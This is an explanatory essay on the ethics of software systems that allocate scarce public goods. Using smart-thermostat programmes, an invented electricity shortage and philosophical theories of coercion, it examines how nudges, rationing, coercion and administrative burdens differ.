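# Nudging, Rationing and Coercion by Automated Allocation Systems: When Preventing Harm Justifies Steering People

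## What does it mean for an automated system to steer people while it shares out scarce goods?

Public bodies share out scarce goods such as donor organs, social housing, places on treatment programmes and, on the hottest or coldest days, electricity. An *allocation system* is software that decides, or helps officials decide, who receives such a good. Some do little more than add up points on a waiting list, while others predict which applicant will benefit most or adjust the electricity supply to thousands of homes at once.

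People often apply through the same software that allocates the goods. Its designers choose which option appears first, which boxes are already ticked and when a reminder goes out. These decisions form the *choice architecture*, meaning how options are presented, ordered and preset when people choose. They affect how much people ask for, and an operator who is short of supply has an interest in people asking for less. *Indirect steering* means changing what people do by shaping how options appear or how easy they are to choose, without ordering, forbidding or threatening anything. The motive can be good. If enough households use less air conditioning on a hot afternoon, they prevent a blackout, which can kill people during a heatwave. But people may not know that anyone is steering them, and they may have had no say in whether the cause was good enough.

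Governments now use AI widely, though mostly for more routine work than allocating scarce goods. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports some use in 35 of 36 member countries, and use in public services in 27. The survey covers 2023 and 2024 and lacks Germany and the United States, so the figure for public services is probably low by now. Staff mostly use generative AI, the kind that writes text, to draft, search and summarise. Checks are less common than use, with 14 of the 36 countries requiring a risk assessment before deployment and six keeping an open register of algorithms.

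Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses of AI across 41 US federal agencies in 2025. The agencies class 445 of them as "high-impact", meaning that the output is the principal basis for some outcome. Seventeen uses at the Social Security Administration support service delivery and benefits processing. Of the projects whose stage agencies reported, nearly 60 per cent had not got past a pilot. Neither the OECD nor Brookings separately counts systems that share out a scarce good, or those that also steer demand for it, so we can only guess how common the combination is.

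### Deciding and guiding

The legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, divides such software by who makes the final choice. In an automated decision process, a person enters some data and the machine issues a result with no further human involvement. Ticket machines and payday lenders that approve loans by algorithm both work this way. In a decision-guidance process, the software makes suggestions, but the person it targets still decides. A search engine ranks millions of pages, and the user chooses which to open. A driver can ignore Google Maps, which then calculates a new route from the car's new position.

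She is mainly interested in commercial guidance. She warns against assuming that soft guidance must be weak, particularly once a system personalises its suggestions and keeps adjusting them.

Public allocation complicates the division because there are often two people the software could guide, the official who rules on a claim and the person who makes it. Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, is a current example. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* describes a pilot called WISeR in which doctors must seek approval in advance for certain procedures. Contractors use AI to review the requests and issue initial decisions, but a licensed clinician must sign off before any formal denial. The pilot began on 1 January 2026 and may be repealed, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.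 The *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, sets a 72-hour limit for requests submitted through the contractors' own portals.

On paper, WISeR guides the clinician in every case that ends in a denial. How far this is true in practice depends on how often clinicians depart from the software's recommendations. If they almost never do, the decision is effectively automated, even though a clinician signs it.

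Yeung also calls automated decision processes "action-forcing (or coercive) design", using "coercive" more broadly than most philosophers would. A ticket machine that does not print a ticket forces a result without anyone threatening the passenger.

### Three channels of power

A system can leave the final choice with someone and still have a great deal of power over them. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) starts from the simple idea that Alice has power over Bob if she can get him to do things he would not otherwise do. He then distinguishes three ways she can shape his life.

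She can act on his interests, meaning whatever makes his life go better or worse. Breaking his arm is an exercise of power whatever he does next. She can change his options, for instance by threatening to have his arm broken unless he hands over his firm's secrets, which removes the option of staying silent unharmed. Or she can influence his beliefs and desires, perhaps by showing him evidence that the public would benefit if he talked. Lazar counts this last method as power even when it is honest.

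Automated systems can steer people by changing their options, beliefs or desires. When software helps to allocate healthcare, housing or welfare, whoever runs it affects the interests of both those who receive something and those who do not. Software can remove an option, as when a copyright enforcement system blocks the copying of a file, or attach a penalty to it, as when a lender has a leased car disable itself after a missed payment. Search results and targeted messages affect what people believe and want. Governments have begun to experiment with such messages. The OECD's *Behavioural science* describes a project in the United Arab Emirates that tested messages on simulated people generated by a language model trained on demographic data. The simulation could identify the most effective messages, but it often overestimated their effect.

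Lazar also says that it usually matters little whether a system counts as "AI", because simple software raises many of the same questions. Lazar adds that a small influence on each of very many people can amount to a large power over the group. Someone who sways every voter by a fraction of a per cent has hardly any power over one voter but may still decide a close election. The same applies to allocating electricity, where small changes in each person's use can add up to a large change in total demand.

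Several everyday words need a fixed meaning to be useful here, although philosophers dispute exactly what they cover, especially "nudge" and "coercion".

- A *nudge* is a change in choice architecture that predictably alters behaviour while leaving every option open and cheap to take.
- *Rationing* is limiting how much of a scarce good each person gets, by a rule other than willingness to pay.
- *Coercion* is getting someone to act by threatening to make them worse off than they are entitled to be.
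- *Manipulation* is influence that works by misleading people or by using their weaknesses, not by giving them reasons.
- A *harm* is a setback to someone's health, safety or other important interests, compared with how that person would otherwise have fared.

### The Texas thermostats

In June 2021 the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, which operates the state's grid, asked residents to save power by setting their thermostats to 78 degrees Fahrenheit. That same week, some households found their thermostats set higher than they had left them. KPRC 2's *Local residents say smart thermostats were controlled remotely* (2021) reports that Karen Rogers, in Galveston, checked why her family's home was so hot and found an activity log showing that the utility had started a "saving event". Another family was alerted to the change only afterwards, according to AppleInsider's *Texas homes heat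 up as power companies alter smart thermostats*.

The thermostats were enrolled in Smart Savers Texas, a programme run by EnergyHub. The company's software lets utilities adjust devices in people's homes, which engineers call demand response. CenterPoint Energy, the local utility, told KPRC 2 that it had run one of its twice-yearly tests from 2 to 5 p.m. on Wednesday 16 June. By that account, the adjustment was a test, although it came in the same week as the public appeal.

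The television host Tucker Carlson told viewers that power companies had turned up people's thermostats "without their permission". Mulder (2021) rated the claim false in the PolitiFact fact-check *Tucker Carlson distorts Texas' smart thermostat energy conservation programs*. Customers signed up through the app for their thermostat or home security system, which showed them the terms and asked whether they wanted to join. They agreed to increases of up to four degrees, two to ten times a summer, and in return each event entered them in a draw for $5,000 towards their energy bills. They could opt out of a single event or leave the program altogether.

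So customers had given permission, but it is unclear whether they understood what they had permitted. One of Carlson's guests, Chuck DeVore of the conservative Texas Public Policy Foundation, conceded to Mulder that customers have to sign up, but said that most people do not spend much time on the small print. One family who "woke up sweating" had got their thermostat as part of a home security package, and Mulder could not establish why they did not know about the enrolment. These anecdotes from a handful of homes show that some participants were surprised, but not what share were.

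EnergyHub's *Let's talk about Texas* describes the company's programmes as "100% opt-in". The 2026 edition of its *Program Terms and Conditions* for Texas shows how much one sign-up can cover. The terms estimate up to eight events a season but set no limit. They allow adjustments at any hour for testing or in an emergency, which the company and its partners may declare at their own discretion, and they allow automatic re-enrolment from one season to the next. EnergyHub receives roughly $12 to $40 for each kilowatt of reduction, while the household gets a possible saving on its bill and a chance in the draw. These are not the 2021 terms, and the deal Mulder describes sounds narrower.

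Both sides of Yeung's division appear in this programme. The sign-up page guides customers, who decide whether to join. The remote adjustment is an automated decision, but anyone at home can reverse it by turning the temperature back down. The utility has therefore changed the *default*, the option a person gets by doing nothing. Somebody who is out, asleep or unaware of the event gets the warmer house.

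All of Lazar's channels are also present. A hotter afternoon affects people's interests, and the remote setting changes what they have to do to stay cool. A newer programme in Wisconsin better illustrates the effect on beliefs. The utility there says that customers can override an adjustment without losing their rewards. Yet TMJ4's *Customers weigh comfort against savings in We Energies Smart Thermostat program* reports that one customer, Rosana Hernandez, said her thermostat displayed a warning that she could lose rewards if she changed the setting. She left it alone, and some 20 minutes later the thermostat read 83 degrees. If both accounts are right, she could have changed the setting without losing rewards, but the warning led her to think she might lose them. The warning may only have been badly worded, but it had the same effect on her afternoon as a deliberately misleading one would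 have had.

### An invented shortage

Real programmes differ in too many ways to isolate one question at a time, so an invented city with invented figures is useful. Its 100,000 households each draw 1.2 kilowatts at the peak, or 120 megawatts in total. In 2,000 of them, someone depends on electrical medical equipment. On one hot evening the supply is 108 megawatts, which leaves the city 12 megawatts short, a tenth of what people want. If demand does not fall, the operator will have to cut off whole districts.

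A shortfall of a tenth is large, but legislators have thought cuts of that size achievable. Washington state law requires investor-owned utilities to have programmes that can cut peaks by 10 per cent, while Seattle's utility hopes to trim about 2.5 per cent of its maximum load through its programmes, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Why more Washington state utilities want to remotely control your thermostat*.

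The operator might try to rely on volunteers alone. In San Antonio, Mulder reports, the utility can save 128 megawatts by adjusting 150,000 thermostats, or about 850 watts each. At that rate the invented city would need some 14,000 thermostats, one household in seven. About 17 per cent of San Antonio's customers had enrolled, and the same share would be enough in the invented city. But *Arizona utilities offering payments for thermostat control when power grid strained* (Davis-Young, 2025) reports that only about 10 per cent of one large Phoenix-area utility's customers had joined after five years, which would leave the city short. The San Antonio rate also overstates what volunteers in the invented city could save, because homes there draw less power and so have less to cut. The Phoenix utility reckons that 125 megawatts can power around 50,000 homes, or 2.5 kilowatts each, about twice the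 figure for the invented city.

The city's allocation system can do four things about the gap. It can send messages asking people to use less or telling them how much their neighbours are using. It can preset thermostats a few degrees higher and let residents change them back. It can cap each household's use, so that the meter will not supply more. And it can charge a penalty for use above a set amount. The operator may combine these measures, or move from one to the next as the shortage worsens during the evening.

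An equal cap would give every household 1.08 kilowatts. For most people that means a warmer room or a later wash. For someone on a ventilator it could cause serious harm, and so could a preset or message that leads a frightened patient to switch something off. Exempting the 2,000 medical households would take very little power from the rest. They would draw 2.4 megawatts in total, and each other household would lose a further two or three watts. But the operator would have to know which homes to exempt.

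## How do nudging, rationing and coercion differ?

The operator of the invented city can send messages, preset thermostats, cap supply or charge a penalty. The terms "nudge", "rationing" and "coercion" describe different features of such policies. Whether a policy is a nudge depends on how it presents options to people, whether it is rationing depends on how much each person gets, and whether it is coercion depends on how one party gets another to comply. A single policy can have more than one of these features, so the terms are not steps on a single scale from persuasion to force.

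### When a preset counts as a nudge

The working definition of a nudge comes from *Nudge* (2008), by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They write that a nudge works "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". Häyry, Ahola-Launonen and Takala (2023), in *Let the Chips Fall!*, also quote the condition that follows, that a nudge must be "easy and cheap to avoid". So putting fruit at eye level in a shop is a nudge, but banning junk food is not.

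The city's thermostat preset seems to count as a nudge, because a resident who dislikes the warmer room can simply turn the temperature down. The penalty is not a nudge because it changes the economic incentives, and a cap is not one because it removes an option. Messages are harder to classify. Schmidt and Engelen (2020), in *The ethics of nudging*, exclude merely giving reasons or information, partly because it raises none of critics' worries about nudging. On that view, "the grid is short tonight, please use less" is an ordinary request. Telling people how little their neighbours are using is closer to a nudge. Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, gives the example of someone who hears that 86 per cent of people wear seat belts and puts hers on without noticing that the figure influenced her.

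Rewards also make nudges harder to classify. If the on-screen warning in the Wisconsin thermostat programme had been accurate, Rosana Hernandez would have lost her reward by turning the temperature down, and the preset would have been partly a financial incentive.

There is disagreement about how easy a nudge must be to avoid. The philosopher Yashar Saghai requires it to be "easily resistible". Schmidt and Engelen explain that people want very different things from life, so they should be able to resist a nudge easily. Defaults can have trouble meeting this requirement. They leave every option open, but they can have a considerable effect when the choice is confusing and people lack information. A defender of nudging can say that a default this hard to resist is no longer a nudge. That preserves the definition but doesn't make the default any easier for a household to resist. It seems better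 to say, as Schmidt and Engelen also suggest, that steering should be easy to resist whether or not it counts as a nudge.

A shortage makes that harder to honour. Schmidt and Engelen point out that a cafeteria would be pleased to sell 10 per cent more apples even if 90 per cent of its customers ignored the nudge. The city, however, has to save 12 megawatts. If its preset saves 150 watts in each home (another invented figure), the plan fails once more than 20,000 of the 100,000 households opt out. The operator therefore has a strong incentive to make the override hard to find.

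Asking whether people can resist an influence is the wrong test when they don't notice the influence. Blumenthal-Barby, criticising an older test of this sort from medical ethics, observes that someone who conceals an option, or uses a cue that works below awareness, need not apply much pressure, because the other person does not know there is anything to resist. A resident who sleeps through the start of a preset is in that position until she wakes up hot. A preset is therefore "easy to avoid" only if residents can easily find out about it and undo it, which requires a notice they will see and a working button.

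The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch object on different grounds. As Blumenthal-Barby reports their view, every influence other than rational persuasion reduces a person's control over her own evaluations and deliberation. Counting her remaining options does not measure this loss of control. A resident who keeps the preset out of inertia could have changed it, but the operator's planning explains the result better than her own deliberation does.

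Schmidt and Engelen reply that removing the nudge often gives people no more control. A thermostat has to come with some factory setting, and most people would have left that one alone too. They concede, however, that deliberate steering raises worries about manipulation and the abuse of power that accidental influences do not. The manufacturer also chose its factory setting deliberately, but it was not trying to get those residents to use less electricity that evening, and it could not change the setting again at seven o'clock.

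### What rationing changes

A nudge lets a household decide how much electricity to use. Rationing fixes or caps that amount, but it need not influence how the household makes its choices. Under a cap of 1.08 kilowatts, a family that still wants 1.2 cannot have it, but it can choose whether to run the oven or the air conditioner within that limit.

That cap gives each household 120 watts less than it wants, and exempting the 2,000 medical homes takes only about 2 more watts from each of the others. Even if each medical home needed 2.4 kilowatts, twice the normal amount, the others would get only about 27 watts less than under the equal cap, or about what three LED bulbs use. The loss to other households is therefore too small to be an argument against exempting these homes.

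Real households differ in how much power they want, so an equal cap does not require an equal sacrifice. Suppose half the city wants 0.8 kilowatts and half wants 1.6, which still averages 1.2. A cap of 1.08 would save more than necessary, because the small users would not reach it. A cap of 1.36 kilowatts would exactly fit the supply, taking 240 watts from every large user and nothing from the small ones. Cutting everyone by a tenth would save the same 12 megawatts but take 80 watts from each small user. Both methods are rationing, since neither allocates power by willingness to pay, and choosing between them requires deciding what is fair.

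Rationing can be open or hidden. If the city announces at noon that no home will get more than its cap after six, people can cook early, go to a relative's or call about a ventilator. If the operator instead slows car chargers without telling anyone, while the app still displays "charging", the saving may be the same, but a nurse who needs a full battery at five in the morning won't find out until then that the car isn't fully charged. People can't appeal against a limit they don't know about. Those with special needs also won't come forward, which is a serious drawback for an operator trying to find 2,000 medical homes.

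Eligibility rules can hide a limit even better. Jørgensen (2023) points out in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City* that American women were not eligible for credit in their own name until 1974. Similarly, an allocation system whose application form has no category for home dialysis may never record a refusal to a dialysis patient, so the limit would not show up in the statistics on refused claims. Officials can also hold demand down with an ordeal, such as a queue or a long form, without fixing any amount.

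A ration limits what people use only if something holds them to it. The city could ask households to stay below 1.08 kilowatts, charge those that go over, or set the meters so that none can. All three methods might produce the same distribution, but only the charge involves anything like a threat.

### Threats, offers and baselines

Modern work on coercion starts from a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The penalty fits his conditions well, as simplified in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*. The operator wants to stop a household drawing more than 1.08 kilowatts. It tells the household that going over will bring a penalty, which makes going over less attractive than staying under. The household believes this and stays under, partly to avoid the penalty.

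All the conditions have to hold, so a household that pays up and carries on has not been coerced, and neither has one that is away on holiday. According to Kiener's *Coercion*, most theorists agree that coercion has to succeed, though others treat it as a technique that can fail. For an operator that sends the same notice to 100,000 homes, treating coercion as a technique is more practical, because otherwise the notice coerces some recipients and not others, and nobody can tell which.

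Nozick's list describes a disadvantage attached to an action, but an offer can attach one too, since anyone who turns down a job gives up the wage. Kiener explains that threats and offers are usually distinguished by their effect: a threat would make someone worse off for not complying, while an offer would make them better off for complying. Both are judged against a situation that Nozick called the *baseline*. He distinguished a statistical baseline, which is what would normally happen, from a moral one, which is what morality requires.

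In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning says he will not beat him tomorrow if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a threat compared with what the slave is owed, which is no beating and no slavery. Nozick held that the right baseline is whichever of the two the recipient prefers, so the slave faces a threat.

Other philosophers doubted that the recipient's preference should decide this, and Harry Frankfurt doubted the statistical baseline itself. *Coercion* (2026), a university ethics handout, summarises the point with the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than they were, but he has only made them a poorer offer. Similarly, if an electricity company triples its price after six o'clock, customers are worse off than they were last week, but few people would say that anyone had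 threatened them. Most people would be more troubled if the company tripled the price of the few hundred watts that keep insulin cold. The two cases differ in what the customer is owed, which a statistical baseline leaves out.

Alan Wertheimer therefore used a moral baseline. On his "two-pronged" theory, as Kiener describes it, a proposal coerces someone only if it is wrongful and the person is entitled to give in to it. Someone who damages a car to save his own arm meets the second condition, but someone who kills to save his flowers does not. Similarly, a carer who switched off a relative's ventilator to avoid a $5 penalty could not plead that the penalty had coerced her, however wrongful it was.

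Theories like Wertheimer's are *moralised*, because they build a moral judgement into the definition of coercion. They explain why "sleep with me or I will fire you" seems coercive and "do your job or I will fire you" does not. Critics answer that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is plainly coercing someone, and rightly so. They also object that moralised theories are circular, because we would have to know whether the city's penalty is wrongful before we could say whether it coerces residents, when we wanted to know whether the city may coerce them.

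That is a fair complaint against the definition used so far, which depends on what people are entitled to. Under that definition, a fair and lawful penalty for exceeding a fair cap is not coercion. Political philosophers would find this odd, because they routinely call a state's use of force coercive whether or not it is justified. The definition is still worth keeping to distinguish threats from offers. The law's ordinary penalties can be called enforcement, and they still need a justification.

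### "Accept the preset or lose your priority"

Suppose the invented city's operator may have to cut power to individual homes, and homes with priority are among the last to lose it. The operator sends the message "accept the thermostat preset tonight or lose your priority".

One recipient depends on a ventilator, and the city has a duty to keep her supplied. If she refuses the preset, she will be worse off than she is entitled to be, so the message is a threat. It would be a threat even if the preset were harmless and she would gladly have accepted it if asked.

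Another household has no special need and has never had a claim to priority. It gets the same proposal in friendlier words: it will move up the list if it accepts the preset. This is an offer, because if the household refuses, it goes without an advantage that nobody owed it.

A third home belongs to a retired councillor whose power has always stayed on only out of habit. Here the baselines give different results, and they are the reverse of those in Nozick's example. The operator is threatening to take something away if we compare the message with what normally happens, but is only proposing to stop doing the councillor a favour if we compare it with what he is owed.

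Priority is also complicated because one home can move up only if another moves down. Leaving the medical homes aside, an operator with no scheme would close the 12-megawatt gap by switching off 10,000 homes that draw 1.2 kilowatts each. If it chose them by lot, every home would face a 10 per cent risk. If 40,000 households accept the preset, they become safe, and the operator can switch off only the 60,000 that refused. If each accepting household saves only 50 watts, the gap shrinks to 10 megawatts, but the operator must still switch off about 8,300 homes, and the risk to those who refused rises to nearly 14 per cent. If each saves 150 watts, the operator switches off only 5,000 homes, and the risk to those who refused falls to about 8 per cent.

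Households that accept the offer make everyone safer if they each save more than 120 watts, the cut every household would take under an equal cap. If they save less, they make themselves safer by making their neighbours less safe, and a household that thinks it is owed an equal chance can reasonably call the supposed offer a threat.

All this assumes that someone other than the operator has decided who is owed what. Suppose that in June the terms of service guarantee priority to homes with medical equipment. In July, new terms describe priority as a benefit for customers who take part in the preset scheme, and the message goes out the next day. Under the July terms nobody is owed priority, so the proposal to the woman with the ventilator has become an offer, although only one paragraph of the terms has changed. An allocation system that sets entitlements also sets the baseline, so it can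 turn its operator's threats into offers by changing the rules first.

A moral baseline blocks this trick only if "owed" means more than "promised in the current terms". The standard has to come from something the operator does not control, such as a statute or the patient's need. Even then, there may be no single standard. Wertheimer himself allowed that different baselines suit different disputes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*. People also disagree about what anyone is owed in a shortage, which is often why an allocation system exists.

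Kiener describes several philosophers' attempts to avoid that disagreement. David Zimmerman held that even an offer coerces if the person making it actively keeps the other from something better. An operator that withdraws unconditional priority and then offers it only in return for compliance seems to be a clear case of this. Serena Olsaretti holds that a threat coerces when it would leave someone unacceptably worse off, judged by an objective list of needs. Joel Feinberg asked whether the person's only choices are to comply or suffer an unacceptable consequence. The woman with the ventilator has a strong complaint under all three tests, whatever the July terms contain. The complaint is much weaker for a household with an ordinary fridge and a slightly higher risk of an evening without power.

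A threat to a ventilator patient's priority is also easily serious enough to cancel her consent, so if she taps "accept", the operator should not treat the tap as agreement. Kiener warns that some threats wrong a person without being serious enough to cancel their consent, as when somebody threatens to break a window unless its owner signs a contract.

### Coercion without a threat

These theories mostly concern pressure on somebody's will. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, thinks this is the wrong starting point, because a prison is extremely coercive even though the prisoner does not have to decide to stay. He prefers an older idea, that a powerful party coerces by using a large difference in power to constrain what someone else can do, for example by threatening or disabling them. In an earlier paper, *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the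 Coercer*, he calls theories "coercee-focused" when they explain coercion by how the threatened person's situation changes. His own theory looks mainly at what the coercer can do.

Anderson's account suits automated systems, where the person affected may feel no pressure because nobody has asked her anything. It also needs no baseline, because it depends less on whether the operator owes a household priority than on whether the operator has the power to disrupt that household's life and is using it. His examples of such power include denying people the material means to live and, more recently, shutting them out of banking. For most modern homes, cutting off electricity is another example. He adds that an official who keeps to her role does not herself coerce anyone, though the state may be coercing through her. A city could therefore be coercing residents even if no employee cut off their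 power.

Anderson's theory covers only power that stops people acting across a wide range of activities, and losing 120 watts hardly does that. He also treats people differently if they brought their weakness on themselves. Finding a man in a hole he carelessly fell into is different from digging the hole and pushing him in. Households that enrolled in a thermostat programme for a chance in a prize draw are partly responsible for their position, while a household whose enrolment came bundled with a home security package is much less responsible.

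A cap built into the meter is the hard case for all these theories. *Pre-emptive control* means making an unwanted action impossible instead of punishing it. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) lists pre-empting, nudging, coercing and forcing as separate ways of using power. In one of its examples, users of Meta's virtual world were groping each other's avatars. Meta gave every avatar a boundary that others cannot cross, instead of forbidding the groping. Lazar writes that when software mediates everything people do to each other, "refusal is impossible unless it is intentionally designed in".

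The meter cap is a way of rationing, but that term describes only the resulting shares, not how the operator enforces them. The cap is not a nudge, because it removes an option. It also doesn't meet Nozick's conditions for coercion, because the operator need not communicate anything, and a household that never hears of the cap cannot comply out of fear. Nor is it physical coercion in the usual sense, which involves moving or confining someone's body. Anderson could call it coercion if it disabled people broadly enough. Cutting the power completely would qualify, but cutting it by a tenth probably would not.

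Jørgensen doubts that pre-emption is as new, or as peculiar to software, as Lazar suggests. A park bench with armrests in the middle stops people lying down without threatening anyone, and law pre-empts too, by deciding who can marry or hold office. She argues that the important difference is between kinds of option. Whoever runs an institution can completely remove options that exist only because the institution recognises them, but all-purpose abilities are hard to block because people can exercise them in many ways. For example, when the authorities in China and Russia suppressed criticism, protesters held up blank sheets of paper and people still understood them.

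We can use her distinction to predict what would happen in the city. People can get round a cap on electricity with a battery, a camping stove or an extension lead from next door. But priority status exists only in the operator's database, so a home that the software does not recognise as eligible has no way to get it. Ordinary households can therefore evade some of the operator's power, but its power over the ventilator patient is close to total.

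Pre-emption also takes away the chance to disobey for a good reason. Under a penalty, a man whose mother is overheating can run the air conditioner, pay the penalty and contest it later, but the meter cap stops him from running it. An emergency override would restore that chance, and the city could check afterwards whether people had used it honestly.

### One scale of severity, or several?

| Method | What it changes | What refusal costs | What the person can see |
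|---|---|---|---|
| Preset that residents can undo | The starting temperature | A moment at the thermostat | The new setting, if someone is home and awake |
| Announced ration | How much each home gets | Depends on how the operator enforces it | The limit and the reason for it |
| Hidden ration | How much each home gets | Nobody gets a chance to refuse | A slow charger, with no explanation |
| Penalty, or threatened loss of priority | The consequences of using more | The penalty, or a higher risk of losing power | The threat, which works only if people know of it |
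| Limit built into the meter | What is possible | Refusal is impossible without an override | A cut-out, perhaps with no reason given |

The best argument for a single scale is that refusing can become more burdensome by small steps. Kiener describes an argument by Caloia about researchers in El Paso, Texas, who put mirrors inside shopping carts so that customers would think about their weight while buying food. Nothing was forbidden and nobody paid more. Caloia argues that shame can make refusing such a nudge unpleasant enough that the nudge becomes coercive. If so, there may be no sharp line between nudging and coercion.

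Two methods can differ even when the border between them is blurred. As the shame grows, the mirror stops working as a reminder and starts working as a punishment, which is a different method. Rationing doesn't fit naturally on a scale of how much a person loses by refusing, because a ration may leave nothing to refuse. Medical ethics had a similar scale, with rational persuasion at one end, coercion at the other and everything in between classed as manipulation. Blumenthal-Barby objects that a professor who gives extra credit for attending a lecture would then count as a manipulator. She replaces the scale with five overlapping categories and warns against judging whether an act is wrong by its category alone.

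Nudging, rationing and coercion are better understood as different in kind, and each can be mild or severe. A $1 penalty is a trivial threat. A preset that lets a sleeping ninety-year-old's bedroom heat up for three hours meets the usual definition of a nudge, but it could kill him. An operator who assumed that nudges are always gentler than threats would choose the preset over the penalty.

### Nudging shoppers, coercing shopkeepers

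The same policy can also be a nudge to some people and coercion to others. Häyry and colleagues show this with the example of fruit placed at eye level. Shoppers remain free to buy crisps, but shopkeepers have to rearrange their shelves and may not want to. Their customers may be used to finding the crisps where they are, and the evidence that healthier displays are profitable is too weak to persuade them. Lying to shopkeepers about the profits would violate Thaler's own requirement that nudges be honest. Public authorities that want the fruit moved in every shop therefore have to use subsidies or regulation. Regulation needs sanctions, so under it shopkeepers can no longer arrange their shops as they like without a penalty.

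Häyry and colleagues do not conclude that rules forcing shopkeepers to nudge are wrong. Libertarians, who think the state should do little beyond protecting people and property, would have to reject such rules. This is awkward for Thaler and Sunstein, who called their approach "libertarian paternalism". Utilitarians could accept the rules if the gain in health outweighed the inconvenience to shops. People who would restrict freedom only to prevent harm to others would find the rules harder to justify, because a shopkeeper who fails to promote fruit has not obviously harmed anyone. But Häyry and colleagues point out that an argument good enough to justify coercing shopkeepers into nudging may also justify other regulation and subsidies, in which case nudging would need justification just as those policies do.

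Their argument is conceptual and rests on one example, so it does not show how often nudges depend on coercion higher up the chain. Energy policy offers at least one likely case. Washington state's law on cutting peak demand binds the investor-owned utilities, which then have to persuade customers to join a programme. The invented city could go further and order every thermostat maker, under threat of a fine, to ship its products with the preset on. This would coerce the manufacturers, though residents could still turn the temperature down.

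## When does an inconvenience become a form of rationing?

Forms, queues and delays reduce demand because some people give up. Nobody has to refuse them, so, unlike households facing a cap or a penalty, they have nothing to contest.

In 2015 American housing assistance reached only 21 per cent of those eligible, mainly because there were too few homes and vouchers, according to *Redistribution*, the economist Amy Finkelstein's lecture notes (2025). The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poor households buy food, has no fixed number of places, yet only 42 per cent of eligible older people had enrolled in 2012, according to *Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019). Applicants have to fill in a form, document their income and expenses and attend an interview. A survey from the late 1990s estimated that applying took about five hours, including two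 trips, though the government has since tried to make it easier.

Economists call such a burden an "ordeal". The political scientists Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan call it an "administrative burden". Thaler popularised the word "sludge" for friction that keeps people from something they would want.

A practical test for rationing is whether the office could serve every eligible person if they all completed the form tomorrow. If it couldn't, the form has determined who goes without. Otherwise, the form is a nuisance that may have saved money. SNAP's paperwork is closer to a nuisance, since the government would pay everyone who qualified. A form for one of 500 protected places on a blackout list is clearly rationing when 2,000 homes need one.

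An inconvenience can be a form of rationing even if nobody meant it to be. *Can Rationing through Inconvenience Be Ethical?* (Nir Eyal, Paul Romain and Christopher Robertson, 2018) counts burdens that move patients or doctors towards the option the health system prefers, whether or not they were designed to. That seems right, because a patient who gives up in a queue goes without treatment even if no manager planned the queue.

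### How a burden can sort claimants

In 1982 the economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued that a pure waste of people's time could make a benefit reach the right people. They assumed that claimants know how much they need the benefit but the office providing it does not, and that a burden can make claimants act on that knowledge.

Suppose a benefit is worth 100 to a needy claimant and 10 to a less needy one, and each counts the time and trouble of filling in the form as a loss of 11. The needy claimant applies and gains 89. The less needy one would lose 1, so he doesn't apply, and the office never has to investigate him.

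Whether the form is worth having depends on what it saves. In the table, each benefit costs the public 50, and 50 of the 100 possible claimants are needy. Both figures are invented.

| Burden | Needy claimant | Less needy claimant | Total gain after public costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Applies, gains 100 | Applies, gains 10 | 500 |
| Costs each of them 11 | Applies, gains 89 | Would lose 1, stays away | 1,950 |
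| Costs the needy 110 and the less needy 5 | Would lose 10, stays away | Applies, gains 5 | −2,250 |

In the second row, 50 needy people waste 550 between them, but the form saves 2,000 by preventing 50 payments that would each have cost the public 40 more than they were worth to the recipient. If only ten of the hundred claimants were less needy, 90 people would waste 990 to save 400. On these figures, the savings exceed the waste only if more than about 22 per cent of claimants are less needy. An official who adds a form to keep out undeserving claims therefore needs a rough idea of how common they are.

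The result reverses in the last row, where the needy claimant is severely ill and has to fill in the form between treatments. The burden of doing so is 110 for her and 5 for a healthy claimant, so only the healthy claimant applies. The programme is now worse than having no programme, because it pays 50 for every benefit worth 10.

Changing the length of the form cannot fix this. The form is 22 times as burdensome for her as for him, but the benefit is worth only ten times as much to her, so any form long enough to deter him would also deter her. Even if the form were only five times as burdensome for her, one that deterred him with a burden of 11 would impose a burden of 55 on her. She would still apply, but her net gain of 45 would be less than the 50 it costs to provide the benefit.

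Inconvenience could deter either richer or poorer people more. An hour in a queue costs a high earner more in lost wages. But the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir argue that poverty imposes a "bandwidth tax", because someone with urgent money problems has less attention to spare for a form. Finkelstein notes that little direct evidence supports this.

The arithmetic also assumes that people know what a benefit is worth to them. In Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's model, a claimant may underestimate that value. If a benefit is worth 100 to a needy person but she thinks it is worth 10, she will not apply when the burden of applying is 11, and she will lose 89. The office sees only that she did not apply, and may conclude that she did not need the benefit.

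### What happened when burdens changed

The best evidence in favour of a burden comes from a cash programme for very poor families in Indonesia. In *Self-Targeting*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 400 villages to one of two enrolment methods. In some villages, an official visited households and automatically enrolled those who passed an asset test. In the others, people had to apply before taking the same test. Beneficiaries were much poorer in the villages that required an application.

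The researchers also varied how far applicants had to travel, but greater distance brought no further improvement. Finkelstein explains that many better-off households had only a tiny chance of passing the test, so even a small burden deterred them and a longer journey would deter few more.

Burdens had a much worse effect on American disability benefits. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied the closure of Social Security offices, where staff help people apply. They compared areas whose nearest office had closed with areas whose office would close later. Applications fell by 10 per cent, but the number of people who got benefits fell by 16 per cent. A typical postcode area had 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer approvals a quarter, or about four lost approvals for every five lost applications. As Deshpande and Li conclude, the closures mostly put off people who would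 have qualified.

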